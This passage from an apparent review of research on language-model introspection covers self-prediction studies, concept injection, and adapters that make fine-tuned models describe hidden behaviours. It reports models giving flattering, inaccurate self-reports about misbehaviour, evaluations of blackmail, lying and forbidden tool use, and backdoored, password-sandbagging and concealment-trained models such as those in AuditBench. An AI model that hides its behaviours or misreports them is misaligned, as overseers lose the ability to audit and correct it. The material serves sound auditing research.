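For the two yes-or-no properties, one answer fits the old behaviour and the other fits the new on prompts where the behaviour has changed. The percentages therefore add up to 100, and random guessing would score 50%. GPT-4o scored 76%, well above chance. Llama scored 30.4%, so it mostly kept describing the options it used to choose. GPT-4 gave the clearest result, with an average of 33.6% for its new behaviour and 12.2% for its old.

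Fine-tuning can also make a model's answers more uniform and so easier to guess. The researchers corrected for this by resampling the test prompts so that guessing the most common answer worked equally well for the old and the new behaviour. GPT-4o's predictions still matched its new behaviour more often than its old behaviour (36.3% against 21.3%).

This is good evidence that the GPT models' predictions follow a change in their weights, but weaker evidence that only the changed model could have made them. The researchers argue that another model trained on the same Claude answers would probably not change in the same way on new prompts, but they did not train one to test this, and they call the evidence indirect. The predictions were also wrong about the new behaviour nearly two thirds of the time.

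Binder and colleagues noticed that training on more than these 1,000 answers made models lose the ability to predict their own behaviour. Early tests suggested that mixing in some self-prediction examples would lessen this effect, but they left such examples out to keep the experiment simple. Ordinary fine-tuning on a larger dataset could therefore change a model's behaviour and also destroy its ability to predict that behaviour.

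*Introspective Coupling* (2026) describes a similar effect in Qwen3-8B, trained to explain its answers to exam questions that contained hints. The model's behaviour changed considerably during training, so the researchers kept regenerating the training explanations and controlled what share of them accurately described the model at that point. When at least 70% were accurate, the model's explanations fitted its current behaviour better than its original behaviour. At 60% or less, they fitted neither well. A model's self-descriptions can apparently keep up with changes in its behaviour if enough of the training explanations are accurate.

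### Long answers and unfamiliar tasks

The trained models' accuracy drops quickly for later words in the response. GPT-4o correctly predicted the first word of its response 61.6% of the time, the second 15.1% and the third 8.6%. Binder and colleagues also asked models to predict the name of the main character in a story they would write, the length of a response, and whether a film review would be positive. Most models did no better on these than if they had always guessed the most common answer.

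In other cases, a model could predict its own behaviour, but no better than another model could. Llama learned to predict whether it would change an answer when the user asked "Are you sure?", with 74.5% accuracy against a baseline of 50%. GPT-4o, trained on the same task, predicted Llama's behaviour with 76.5% accuracy.

The training did not produce broader self-knowledge either. On a broad test of what a model knows about itself and its situation, the self-prediction model scored 0.48 and a control model scored 0.49. The control model was trained on similar tasks, but with examples in the prompt so that it needed no self-knowledge. The self-prediction model improved from 0.26 to 0.41 on one part of the test, but that part asks a model to predict its own tokens, which closely resembles the training. It did not become better at judging whether its answers would be correct, and it still did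 poorly at coordinating with copies of itself.

### Is it only simulation?

Self-simulation, in which a model works out its answer internally before predicting it, would explain this pattern. Such a model should be able to predict a single-word answer but not a story, because it cannot compose a story before producing the first token of its prediction.

But self-simulation also gives a reason to doubt that the models learned anything about themselves. The training may only have taught them to ignore the words "suppose you were asked", which leaves the question "What is the second character of the next country in this list?" Answering it takes two steps that the model doesn't write out, much like naming the Nobel laureate of the year Taylor Swift was born. On this view, Llama predicts itself well because the country it computes is the one it would have given anyway, while GPT-4o computes a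 different country.

Binder and colleagues' definition of introspection leaves the mechanism open, so it allows for self-simulation. They add that a model cannot succeed merely by repeating its usual answer, because it must extract a property of an answer it has not written. The task also differs from the Nobel question, which any capable model can answer by combining the two public facts. GPT-4o could not work out Llama's next country even from thousands of Llama's answers.

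The reply succeeds under the paper's definition of privileged access. But the sceptic is right that this self-knowledge is very limited, since a model can have it without any general description of itself. A person who knows that they dislike violent films can predict, without composing the review, that they would pan a slasher film. The models mostly failed at predictions like this.

Simulation uses the model's current weights, so changing the weights also changes the prediction. This would explain why GPT-4o's predictions shifted after it was trained on Claude's answers, but the researchers did not examine the models' internals to confirm it.

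### Predicting the effect of an edited prompt

Two studies from August 2026 test a more practical kind of self-prediction, in which a model predicts whether a change to the prompt would change its answer. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) covers this and eight other tasks, such as estimating how often a feature would appear in the output or writing an edit that would reverse the answer. Its prompts came from collections on mathematics, coding, safety and social bias.

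They report a skill score, which is the model's score minus the score of a simple rule that ignores the particular example, such as always predicting "no change".

The tested models had some skill at predicting their own answers but made simple mistakes. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both solved a mathematics problem whose answer is 623. After the researchers added a short misleading statement, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten attempts and Gemini in all ten. Both had predicted that the edit would make no difference. Claude Opus 4.7 predicted a 92% chance that its code would call at least one of a list of built-in functions, reasoning that this was the standard approach. Only one of its five programs did. It seems to have relied on knowledge of how people usually write code rather than of its own habits.

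Zeng and colleagues trained models to predict their own answers using prompts from roughly 100 public datasets. A helper model proposed edits meant to change or preserve the target model's answer, and the researchers ran the target on both versions to see whether its answer changed. They then used reinforcement learning, rewarding the target for accurate predictions and for following the answer format. Training on a mixture of the tasks raised average skill in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B on datasets held out of training. It also helped the 4- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3.

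The training method affected how far the gains spread. Practice on a single task often improved Llama's performance on others too, but unevenly. Supervised fine-tuning on the same data did not transfer reliably to other kinds of question, and later reinforcement learning did not fix this. The researchers also trained models to predict how a judge would score their behaviour in a long conversation if an earlier turn were edited. This improved the single-prompt skills of Llama and GPT-OSS-20B but reduced those of Qwen3-8B.

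*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) started from odd behaviour in real conversations. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B misread a function called randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 attempts, it gave the output range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. When an investigating model renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error occurred only once in 30 attempts.

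The researchers turned thousands of such experiments into yes-or-no questions. They showed a model its own conversation and asked whether a certain edit would change a certain behaviour. The right answer was "yes" if the edit had changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points and "no" if the change was 15 points or less. They trained Qwen3-8B on investigations by Claude Opus, but trained the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on investigations it had run on itself, so the larger model's gains cannot come from copying a stronger investigator.

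They then tested both models in the hint setting, which the training had not targeted. In this setting, the prompt contains a cue, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours answer B, and the model has to say whether its answer would change without the cue. Earlier training for this setting had transferred only narrowly, for instance from one form of hint to another. Both models improved substantially and came close to or matched Claude Opus 4.8, which saw the same conversations and questions.

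They also improved on new investigations, including some based on conversations from an automated safety-testing tool that had supplied no training data. The researchers scored these by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen true claim above a randomly chosen false one. Both models came within 0.03 of Opus's score. This is a strong result for the 8-billion-parameter model, but it does not clearly show that either model had information about itself beyond what a capable outsider could infer from the conversation.

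Training on free-form explanations of the behaviour worked less well. In the hint setting, the larger model's accuracy at attributing its answer to the cue rose from 0.59 to 0.68, but the smaller model did not improve. On the new investigations, explanations produced after training helped weak models predict the behaviour but misled strong ones, because the explanations often contained specific but incorrect details.

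Neither study found that a model consistently predicts itself better than another model can. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on facts about themselves and about each other. Each time, the model trained on facts about the other did as well as the model trained on facts about itself. Zeng and colleagues found that Qwen could predict Llama's behaviour better than Llama could, although a comparison of Qwen3-8B with GPT-OSS-20B did show an advantage for self-prediction on one task.

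Limits on self-simulation may explain why these results differ from those of 2024. A model can compute a country's name internally, but it can hardly work through a long explanation of a program, under two versions of the prompt, before it answers "yes" or "no". So it has to rely on general knowledge of how models respond to such edits, which another model can learn equally well. Size may matter too, since most of these comparisons used models with 8 billion parameters, and GPT-3.5 had almost no advantage in the original study.

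*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) is harder to fit into this account. It measured how much a model's explanation of its behaviour helps a different model predict that behaviour. The model's own explanations helped more than those from models of other families, even stronger ones. Some models may have benefited from seeing their own written reasoning, but the advantage also appeared in the Gemma 3 models, which do not write out reasoning before answering.

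### What self-prediction covers

Each of these predictions is about the model's current behaviour on a particular prompt that someone has supplied, not its behaviour after further training. The predictions would reveal a side effect of fine-tuning only if someone asked about a prompt on which it appears, and as Binder and colleagues acknowledge, one could simply run that prompt instead.

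## Testing whether a self-report is about the particular model

A model can describe its own behaviour correctly without knowing anything about itself. Suppose an assistant says that it would give in to a user's objections more often on moral philosophy than on geography, and tests confirm this. If most assistants behave this way, another assistant would have given the same answer and also been right. The model needed only a general idea of how assistants behave, which it could have learned from the many texts about them.

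Binder and colleagues addressed this problem for single prompts by having one model predict another's behaviour. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar address it for general tendencies, which users would usually want to know about.

### Nine evaluations and a ceiling

The study used nine evaluations, which measure how often a model abandons a correct answer under pushback, favours some applicants over others, answers exam questions correctly, picks a wrong answer because it earns more points, lies under pressure, uses forbidden tools, breaks an airline's rules for a customer, transfers that customer to a human, and resorts to blackmail or worse when its goals are threatened.

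Each evaluation measures the model's rate in different conditions, such as exam subjects, and a prediction method estimates each of these rates. The method's score is the correlation r between the estimated and measured rates across conditions. This score depends on whether the method identifies the conditions in which the model behaves worse, not on whether it gets the overall level right. A method that gives the same estimate for every condition scores zero.

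Six of the study's twelve model entries are small or mid-sized models. The other six are Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each tested with and without written reasoning.

Even a perfect predictor could not reach a correlation of 1, because a rate measured on 20 questions depends partly on chance. The researchers therefore estimated a noise ceiling, the highest correlation that could be expected, for each model and evaluation. They simulated repeated measurements, computed how well these agreed with one another (the reliability), and took the square root of the reliability as the ceiling. They dropped cases with a reliability below 0.5 and cases in which the model behaved identically in every condition. For instance, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 never chose the harmful action in the blackmail scenarios, so the conditions could not be ranked for those models.

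They also estimated how much there was for a model to know about itself in particular. If the average behaviour of the other models correlates with this model's behaviour at r(pool), and the noise ceiling is c, then

model-specific share = 1 − (r(pool)/c)²

This share is about 0.04 for exam accuracy, since models largely find the same subjects hard, and about 0.97 for breaking the airline's rules. We therefore learn very little when a model fails to predict its own exam results better than others can, but more when it fails on the airline task. The share is only an upper bound, because a model may be unable to report some of what distinguishes it.

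### Taking the self out of the question

The most important control replaces "you" with "capable AI agents in general" and keeps the other information the same. The table gives the average correlations on test conditions that the researchers set aside until they had finalised their methods.

| What the predictor has to go on | Who the question is about, or who answers | Mean correlation |
|---|---|---|
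| A description of the situation | The model, about itself | +0.04 |
| A description of the situation | The model, about AI agents in general | +0.16 |
| The model's measured rates in other conditions | The model, about itself | +0.19 |
| The model's measured rates in other conditions | Claude Sonnet 4, as an outside analyst | +0.28 |
| The exact test items | The model, about itself | +0.24 |
| The exact test items | The model, about AI agents in general | +0.28 |
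| The exact test items | The other models, each about itself, averaged | +0.35 |
| The other models' measured behaviour | Nobody | +0.53 |

More information helps, but asking about the model itself does not. When the exact items were shown, the generic question did about as well as the personal one, since the gap between +0.24 and +0.28 is too small to distinguish from zero. The +0.35 for the other models' answers is somewhat inflated, because averaging tends to cancel errors in individual answers.

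A fairer comparison correlates each model's answers with its own behaviour and with the behaviour of other models. The correlations were +0.27 and +0.25 respectively, a self-advantage of +0.02.

A model could use self-knowledge to answer the generic question, in which case equal scores would not show that it lacks such knowledge. There is some evidence that this happens. When Blandfort and Pawar showed models exam questions and asked how another, named model would score, the answers fitted the exam results of the model answering (+0.28) better than those of the named one (+0.21). But if models regularly did this, their answers should fit their own behaviour clearly better than other models' behaviour, and in the final test the fit was only barely better. Blandfort and Pawar also rewrote the text around the test items in the third person but left the items unchanged, so that "you" could appear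 only in the items before the final question. Asking about the model and asking about a typical assistant then gave correlations of +0.37 and +0.38.

The results suggest slight self-knowledge. After the researchers statistically removed whatever the other models' behaviour could predict, the answers given with the exact items in view still correlated at +0.12 with the model's behaviour. Most of this correlation came from the discrimination and pushback evaluations, and some of it may reflect the model interpreting the items differently from the other models.

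Larger models did not clearly do better either. On the four evaluations that allowed the comparison, frontier models' direct self-reports scored 0.02 higher than those of smaller models (95% confidence interval −0.12 to +0.17), which leaves room for a modest improvement.

### How Llama describes itself under pushback

Llama-3.3-70B's results on the pushback evaluation illustrate these averages. The model answers 20 multiple-choice questions per subject from a standard exam, and the user then insists that a different option is correct. The model's rate for each subject is the share of its correct answers that it abandons.

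When asked how many times out of 100 it would switch its answer after a user objects, Llama says 0 for every subject. A constant answer can't rank the subjects, so this self-report is scored as zero correlation. When Llama instead sees each question with the user's objection and predicts its own reaction, its predicted ranking of the 23 test subjects has a correlation of +0.20 with the actual ranking. Ranking the subjects by how often other models gave in on average yields +0.37, without asking Llama anything. Other models' behaviour is therefore a better guide than Llama's own predictions to the subjects on which Llama is likely to give in.

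The constant zero is also an extreme case of a general bias towards favourable self-reports. On the six evaluations where a high rate means misbehaviour, models estimated rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. When they were shown the exact items, the difference was 9 points. On exam accuracy, models gave higher estimates for themselves than for AI agents in general. The researchers added this analysis after seeing the test results, so it is weaker evidence than their planned comparisons, although models' estimates for themselves were lower on all six misbehaviour evaluations.

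Explaining what the test measured made the denials worse. A Gemini model's average estimate of how often it chose the overvalued answer fell from 75% to 0% when the behaviour was described as picking a wrong answer for points.

Blandfort and Pawar recommend the generic question as equally accurate and less biased. The generic answers were less biased on average, but they were not closer to the truth in individual cases. When models had only a description, the mean absolute error was 0.27 for generic answers and 0.25 for self-reports. For the points-seeking behaviour, self-reports were almost exactly right on average, while the models' estimates for agents in general were 31 points too high.

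### Training a model on its own record

If models lack this knowledge, one could try to teach it to them by measuring a model's behaviour and fine-tuning it on the results. The trouble is that fine-tuning also changes the behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar write one round of such training as

G(M) = finetune(M₀, behaviour(M))

Here M₀ is the base model, behaviour(M) is the record of how a model M behaves, and G(M) is the model produced by training M₀ on behaviour(M). The first round trains M₀ on its own record to produce M₁ = G(M₀). But M₁ no longer behaves quite like M₀, so what it has learned about itself may already be out of date. One could then measure M₁'s behaviour, train M₀ afresh on the new record to get M₂ = G(M₁), and so on. The aim would be a fixed point, M = G(M), where the model's behaviour matches the record it was trained on. The rounds are not guaranteed to converge on one.

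The researchers ran a single round on four models. In the training examples, the model saw a few yes-or-no questions of one kind and had to predict how many of 100 similar questions it would answer yes to. The correct response was its own measured rate. The researchers then tested predictions of the model's acquiescence gap, which is how much more often it affirms a behaviour when "yes" is the affirming answer than when "no" is. A model that says yes to everything has a gap of 1, and one that ignores the wording has a gap of 0. They chose the gap because it differs a lot between models. The table gives correlations over 40 question categories that were absent from the training data.

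| Model | Drift (how far training moved the gap) | Base model's prediction against its own behaviour | Tuned model's prediction against the base model's behaviour | Tuned model's prediction against its own new behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.27 | +0.46 | +0.74 | +0.93 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.12 | +0.76 | +0.95 | +0.85 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.05 | +0.76 | +0.94 | +0.95 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.04 | −0.17 | +0.71 | +0.72 |

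Three of the four models learned to predict the gap much better, and Qwen somewhat better. Gemma's behaviour hardly changed, so it came close to a fixed point in one round. The researchers conclude that Llama, which drifted most, partly describes its old behaviour. Their figures fit that conclusion better for Qwen, whose predictions match its old behaviour more closely than its new behaviour. Llama's predictions match its new behaviour better, although that behaviour was never in the training data. Perhaps the training moved Llama's behaviour towards its descriptions as well as its descriptions towards its behaviour. A developer who checked a tuned model's predictions only against its old behaviour would get a misleading score, too high for Qwen and too low for Llama.

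Drift also makes it harder to tell whether the training improved self-knowledge elsewhere. Gemma's self-report on the discrimination evaluation improved by 0.408, but its behaviour had also become more typical, so the average of other models predicted it better by 0.119. Subtracting this leaves a gain of 0.289 specific to Gemma. The same calculation gives 0.135 for DeepSeek, 0.092 for Llama and 0.065 for Qwen. Only Gemma's gain is convincing, because most of DeepSeek's figure arises from the other models' average predicting its behaviour less well than before, and the study elsewhere excludes Llama's and Qwen's behaviour on this evaluation as too noisy to score.

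The evaluations showed no broad improvement. The researchers also trained models to predict properties of single answers, as Binder and colleagues had done. Llama's accuracy on that task rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, while the average correlation of its general self-reports went from +0.18 to +0.19.

Blandfort and Pawar suggest a reason, which they label as interpretation. When a model reads a prompt, its activations already contain information about the answer it will give, and training only has to connect this information to the report. Its activations on a single prompt don't contain information about how often it caves across hundreds of conversations, so training can only make it memorise the number for a familiar kind of question.

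### What follows for a recently changed model

Apart from this training experiment, the study concerns tendencies that models acquired in their ordinary development, not policies they had just been trained to follow. Its results therefore don't contradict the finding that a gamble-trained model describes itself as bold. General knowledge of AI assistants would lead a model to describe itself the same way before and after fine-tuning, so it can't explain why the description changes, or why two copies trained on opposite choices describe themselves differently. It also can't explain how models reported the random preferences of Macbeth and 99 other characters. A policy of always gambling is also far more unusual among assistants than a slight tendency to give in on some subjects.

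But the study does affect how one should read such reports, because the evidence is in the difference between the base model's answers and the fine-tuned model's. Either answer alone may be worth very little. A user learns almost nothing from a fine-tuned model's report that it never gives in to pushback, because Llama falsely reports the same about itself.

The generic-agent control would also help test the gamble-trained model. If that model also described AI agents in general as bolder, the fine-tuning would have changed how it represents agents, or just its choice of words, rather than how it represents itself in particular. This is plausible because, in a small-scale test, removing "you" from the questions hardly changed a gamble-trained model's answers.

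### Injected concepts

A researcher can rule out general knowledge entirely by putting something into the model that it could not guess from knowing about assistants. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic does this by concept injection. He records a model's activations just before it answers a prompt such as "Tell me about bread" and subtracts the average activations for other words, which gives a vector that represents bread. He then tells the model that a researcher may inject thoughts into it, adds the vector to its activations at one layer, and asks whether it detects an injected thought and what the thought is about. The prompt is the same with and without the injection.

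Lindsey counts a trial as a success only if the model says it detects something before mentioning the concept, and then names the concept correctly. Otherwise the model could infer the concept from its own output, for example by noticing that it keeps talking about bread. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. Anthropic's released models never falsely claimed to detect a concept in 100 trials without an injection. Injecting the same vectors did not make Opus 4.1 say yes to unrelated questions whose correct answer is no, which is evidence against a general tendency to agree.

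The model failed more often than it succeeded. When Lindsey injected the vector for "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm. The model also did much better with the explanation in the prompt. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 responses to injections suggested real awareness of them.

Lindsey sets four criteria for introspective awareness. The report must be accurate, it must depend on the internal state it describes, that dependence must not run through the model's own written output, and the model must internally represent that it is in that state before it says so. The experiment supports the first three criteria in successful trials, but he acknowledges that it gives only indirect evidence for the fourth.

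### Noticing without naming

To succeed in that experiment, a model must both notice an injection and name the concept. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, measured these separately in two large open models, using 821 concepts.

| Model | Highest detection rate at any layer | Highest rate of correct naming at any layer | False claims without an injection |
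|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |

The rates exclude incoherent responses. Qwen's two figures come from different layers, so dividing one by the other doesn't give the share of detected concepts that Qwen named.

Of the 4,733 times that Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 3,542 times. Both models' wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words. If the models had partial access to the injected concept, their wrong guesses should resemble it, as "cake" resembles "bread". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without detecting what it is. On this account, the models sometimes name the concept correctly because the injection makes them more likely to say the word.

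Two further experiments with Qwen support this account. In the first, the researchers stopped the injection at the end of the prompt. Qwen still detected it about as often, but mentioned the right concept much less often when the injection was at a later layer. The second measured how far into the response Qwen's guesses appeared. Wrong guesses came after about 12 words, and correct ones after about 15 words for injections at layer 20 and 43 words at layer 35.

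Part of Qwen's 53.9% detection rate is probably a tendency to say yes to strange questions. At many layers, it claimed that another model had received an injection about as often as it claimed to have received one itself. At layer 30, Qwen made this claim more often about itself, but a strong injection also made it say in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16.3% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Both rates are lower than the detection rate, so these controls don't account for all of it.

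*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* traces this detection inside Gemma 3 27B, with injections at layer 37 of 62. The researchers identified features, which are directions in the model's activations that respond to particular patterns. In the layers just after the injection, a very large number of "evidence carrier" features each respond weakly to changes in certain directions. Together they suppress a smaller set of "gate" features in later layers. The gates push the answer towards "no" by default, so suppressing them allows the model to report a detection.

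When the researchers reset the gates to their normal levels during an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. To test naming separately, they started the model's answer with a claim of detection and let the model fill in the concept. Successful naming fell only from 57.7% to 46.2%. Detection and naming evidently rely on largely different parts of the model, as Lederman and Mahowald inferred from behaviour.

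Training also produces the detection circuit. Before chat training, Gemma reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. Another open model, OLMo, began to tell the difference only when its training moved from imitating good responses to comparing better responses with worse ones. Gemma can also detect far more injections than it normally reports. A single constant vector, trained on other concepts, raised its detection rate by about 75 percentage points without increasing false reports.

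### Is it more than an alarm?

A model that detects an injection may be detecting only that its state is unusual. Singh and colleagues tested this by adding trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B had passed the usual test, but they often labelled these prompts as injections too. When the models could also answer that the text had been manipulated, Llama was close to chance and Qwen mostly chose "no intervention". A general sensitivity to anything unusual would explain both results.

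Reporting where a change occurred is not much stronger evidence. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered OLMo 3 32B's internal processing of one of nine sentences and asked the model which one it was. The finished base model was right 89.6% of the time. But very early in the model's training, when it still performed at chance, a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on the model's activations) found the altered sentence in 98.3% of cases. Before the model had any training, the probe found it in 37.2% of cases, compared with 11% by chance. Because the alteration leaves such an obvious trace, a model could report its location without having wide access to its own workings.

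Many models don't even report whether a run has been altered. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, tested eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters, and none could tell altered runs from unaltered ones better than chance. Probes on two of the models were right 95.8% and 75.0% of the time, so the information was present inside those models. In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026), by contrast, models with as few as 2 billion parameters scored well above chance. In that study, the yes-or-no question had proved misleading for small models because injections made them say yes to anything.

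The wording of the prompt can matter as much as the model. *Latent Introspection* (2026) tested injections only into an earlier part of a conversation. By default, they raised the probability of a "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%, but with the best prompt the model's accuracy reached 84%. Training also helps. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, models fine-tuned for the task in *Steering Awareness* (2025) detected up to 95.5% of injections of new concepts and named 71.2%. The failure to name a concept is therefore not a fixed limit, although such training may teach a new skill rather than reveal an existing one.

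### An injected vector and a fine-tuned one

Injecting a vector into a model's activations resembles some fine-tuning quite closely, because the adapters that Wang and colleagues and Bozoukov and colleagues studied act much like a single added vector. Both shift the activations in a fixed direction, and nothing in the text reveals the shift.

However, an injection experiment tests whether a model can tell that something has just happened to it, while a self-report describes what the model is like. The gamble-trained model correctly calls itself "bold", but it could do so without having noticed any change. This looks more like the naming half of Lederman and Mahowald's result, in which the vector itself makes the right word more likely, than like the detecting half. Detecting a change without identifying it would be of little help here anyway, since the model still wouldn't know whether it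 had become bolder or more cautious.

Whatever lets a model detect an injected concept would probably not detect a fine-tuned change. Injections are often very strong, and Rubin and colleagues' main experiment used a vector four times as long as a typical activation. An injected concept, such as bread, is also unrelated to the conversation. An adapter, by contrast, is active from the first token to the last, so the model has no unaltered part of the conversation to compare with its present state. Training also fits the adapter's changes to the prompts.

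Many changes made by fine-tuning are not equivalent to adding a single constant vector. Injecting a vector also leaves the weights unchanged, so the same circuit still produces the report, whereas fine-tuning can alter that circuit along with the behaviour. Gemma and OLMo gained their ability to detect injections in one stage of training, and another stage could weaken it.

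## Adapters that make a model describe its hidden behaviours and triggers

Models report their own behaviour unreliably without training. Fine-tuning a model on its own measured behaviour can change that behaviour, and it must be repeated for each new model. Researchers can avoid both problems by training a separate LoRA adapter that makes a model report its behaviour. They can attach the same adapter to any fine-tuned version of a given base model and remove it afterwards. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduced this method as Diff Interpretation Tuning.

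### Training one adapter on many copies

To train the adapter, researchers need fine-tuned models with correct descriptions of what each one learned. Such examples hardly exist, so Goel and colleagues start from the description and build a model to match it:

1. They pick a description, such as "the NBA", have another model answer a few hundred questions in the matching way, and fine-tune a copy of the base model on those answers. They repeat this for thousands of descriptions.
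2. They attach the same new adapter to every copy, ask "What topic were you trained on?", and adjust the adapter so that the right description becomes more probable. Everything else stays frozen.
3. They attach the finished adapter to copies that played no part in its training, each with a new topic, and ask the same question.

The second step minimises

L(A) = −(1/n) Σᵢ Σₜ log P(yᵢ,ₜ | qᵢ, yᵢ,₁, …, yᵢ,ₜ₋₁; M + Δᵢ + A)

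Here M is the base model, Δᵢ is the weight change that turned it into copy i, A is the shared adapter, n is the number of copies, qᵢ is the question, and yᵢ,ₜ is the t-th token of the correct description of copy i. This is the ordinary fine-tuning loss, except that the model differs from one example to the next. An adapter that always produced the same answer would be wrong about all but one copy, so a low loss requires answers that depend on Δᵢ.

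### A hidden topic and a missing headline

Goel and colleagues tried the method in two settings. In the first, each copy of the model brings up a particular topic, but only when the message contains a trigger. For example, a copy whose topic is basketball gives an ordinary answer when asked whether language models are smart, but compares them to LeBron James if the message opens with "Your SEP code is 432" followed by three more digits. The researchers made 4,760 such copies, each with its own topic and a random three-digit code, and kept 100 for testing.

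In the second setting, each copy learned to write news stories that all expanded on one headline. The stories spread the headline's content over many sentences, so no single sentence resembled it. The adapter had to recover the headline.

A language model scored each answer from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (nearly identical to the truth). For comparison, the researchers questioned the copies without the adapter and had OpenAI's o4-mini guess from the replies.

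| Method | Topic, Qwen3-4B | Topic, Gemma 3 4B | Headline, Qwen3-4B | Headline, Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One direct question, no adapter | 1.21 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Twenty questions, no adapter | 1.38 | 1.55 | 1.98 | 2.25 |
| Twenty questions with the trigger added | 4.73 | 4.62 | – | – |
| Summary of a story the copy writes | – | – | 3.65 | 4.11 |
| Adapter trained for this setting | 4.76 | 4.82 | 4.22 | 4.56 |
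| Adapter trained for the other setting | 1.22 | 1.16 | 1.25 | 1.08 |

The topic result is the more impressive one. Training keeps each copy close to the base model when the trigger is absent, so an outsider questioning it without the trigger has little evidence of the topic. Even an agent built on GPT-5.1, which could question the copy and the base model side by side, did worse than the fixed list of twenty questions. With the adapter, the copy names its topic about as well as an outsider who knew the trigger could infer it. In the main setting, by contrast, someone who knew the training prompt could do nearly as well as the adapter by asking for a story and summarising it.

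The topic adapter also worked on copies with a kind of trigger it had not seen in training, an invisible character somewhere in the message. It had trained only on copies made with rank-1 adapters, but it also worked on copies made with adapters of ranks up to 64. Its score fell to 2.75 on copies of Qwen3-4B made by fine-tuning all the weights, even though those copies had learned their topics well. The score on the same test with Gemma was 4.58.

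The main limit, shown in the last row of the table, is that an adapter trained on topics was useless for headlines, and vice versa. Goel and colleagues attribute this to the narrow training data and suggest that a larger and more varied set of copies might help.

### Widening the training

*Introspection Adapters* took up that suggestion in April 2026. The researchers made 682 copies, for most experiments from Llama 3.3 70B, in eight categories.

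| Category | Copies | Example of a behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Quirks | 100 | Refers to tidal pools in any context |
| Rare quirks | 100 | Occasionally adds made-up times |
| Backdoors | 100 | Introduces errors only when fixing spelling |
| Heuristics | 98 | Always recommends the cheapest home |
| Harmful roles | 100 | Downplays fire risks |
| Benign roles | 100 | Acts as a safety-minded medical expert |
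| Obscured harmful behaviour | 56 | Fosters unhealthy dependence, often alongside harmless quirks |
| Underperformance | 28 | Answers some questions correctly only when given a password |

They also removed shortcuts, for instance by rewriting responses that stated the heuristic outright and by giving the backdoored copies examples in which a wrong trigger led to a normal answer.

After training with the loss above, the adapter still produced many plausible but false descriptions. The researchers therefore added a second stage based on direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of answers, one better than the other. They attached the adapter to copies of the model with behaviours from a tenth set aside for this stage, collected its reports, and had a language model score each one from 1 to 10 against the truth. A bland report such as "I try to be helpful" gets about 3. They also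 added the true description, counted as a 10, and descriptions of unrelated behaviours, counted as 1. In each training pair, the better report scored at least 7 and the worse one at least 2 points less. Training then increases the log-probability of the better report minus that of the worse one, relative to the same difference under the first-stage adapter.

This stage raised accuracy throughout, most of all on the hardest models. The researchers think it suppresses invented reports. But an adapter trained on 40% of the behaviours did just as well on models from outside the training categories, so they also mention that this stage may simply replace first-stage training that was no longer helping.

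Model size had the largest effect. With an adapter trained on five of the categories, Qwen3 models correctly described new behaviours from those categories in 37.7% of responses at 0.6 billion parameters and 77.3% at 14 billion. Without the adapter, the rate was below 10% at every size. Training the adapter on more categories also helped, but less for unfamiliar kinds of behaviour. On the 14-billion-parameter model, going from one category to seven raised accuracy on the trained categories from 20.5% to 64.4%. On models that other researchers had built to hide their behaviour, accuracy rose from 1.9% with one category to 10.0% with five, with no further gain from adding more.

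### AuditBench

Those models come from *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each version has one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering every user, inventing citations about AI safety or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. Half of the models learned their behaviour from conversations that demonstrate it, and half from invented documents that describe it. The researchers then trained all of them not to disclose it. One method trains the models on answers that another model has edited to remove any disclosure. The other also penalises the original answers, which did disclose the behaviour, and it makes the models harder to investigate.

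An investigating agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questions each model, with or without an extra tool, and then makes ten guesses. A run succeeds if any guess is right. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs.

With the introspection adapter, it succeeded 59% of the time. *Introspection Adapters* reports 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best earlier tool that looks inside the model. The lead over the best rival may be smaller, because Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for a tool that writes many text openings and lets the model continue them outside the chat format. That tool succeeds mostly on the models trained on documents, which have learned to produce text about themselves.

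With the adapter, 50 of the 56 models also described their hidden behaviour correctly at least once. This criterion is generous, because each model answered many questions and could get all but one wrong. The models trained on documents also don't meet the usual condition for behavioural self-awareness, because their training contained descriptions of the behaviour. Still, at least 22 of the 50 must be models that learned from demonstrations, though some of those later saw descriptions as examples of what not to say.

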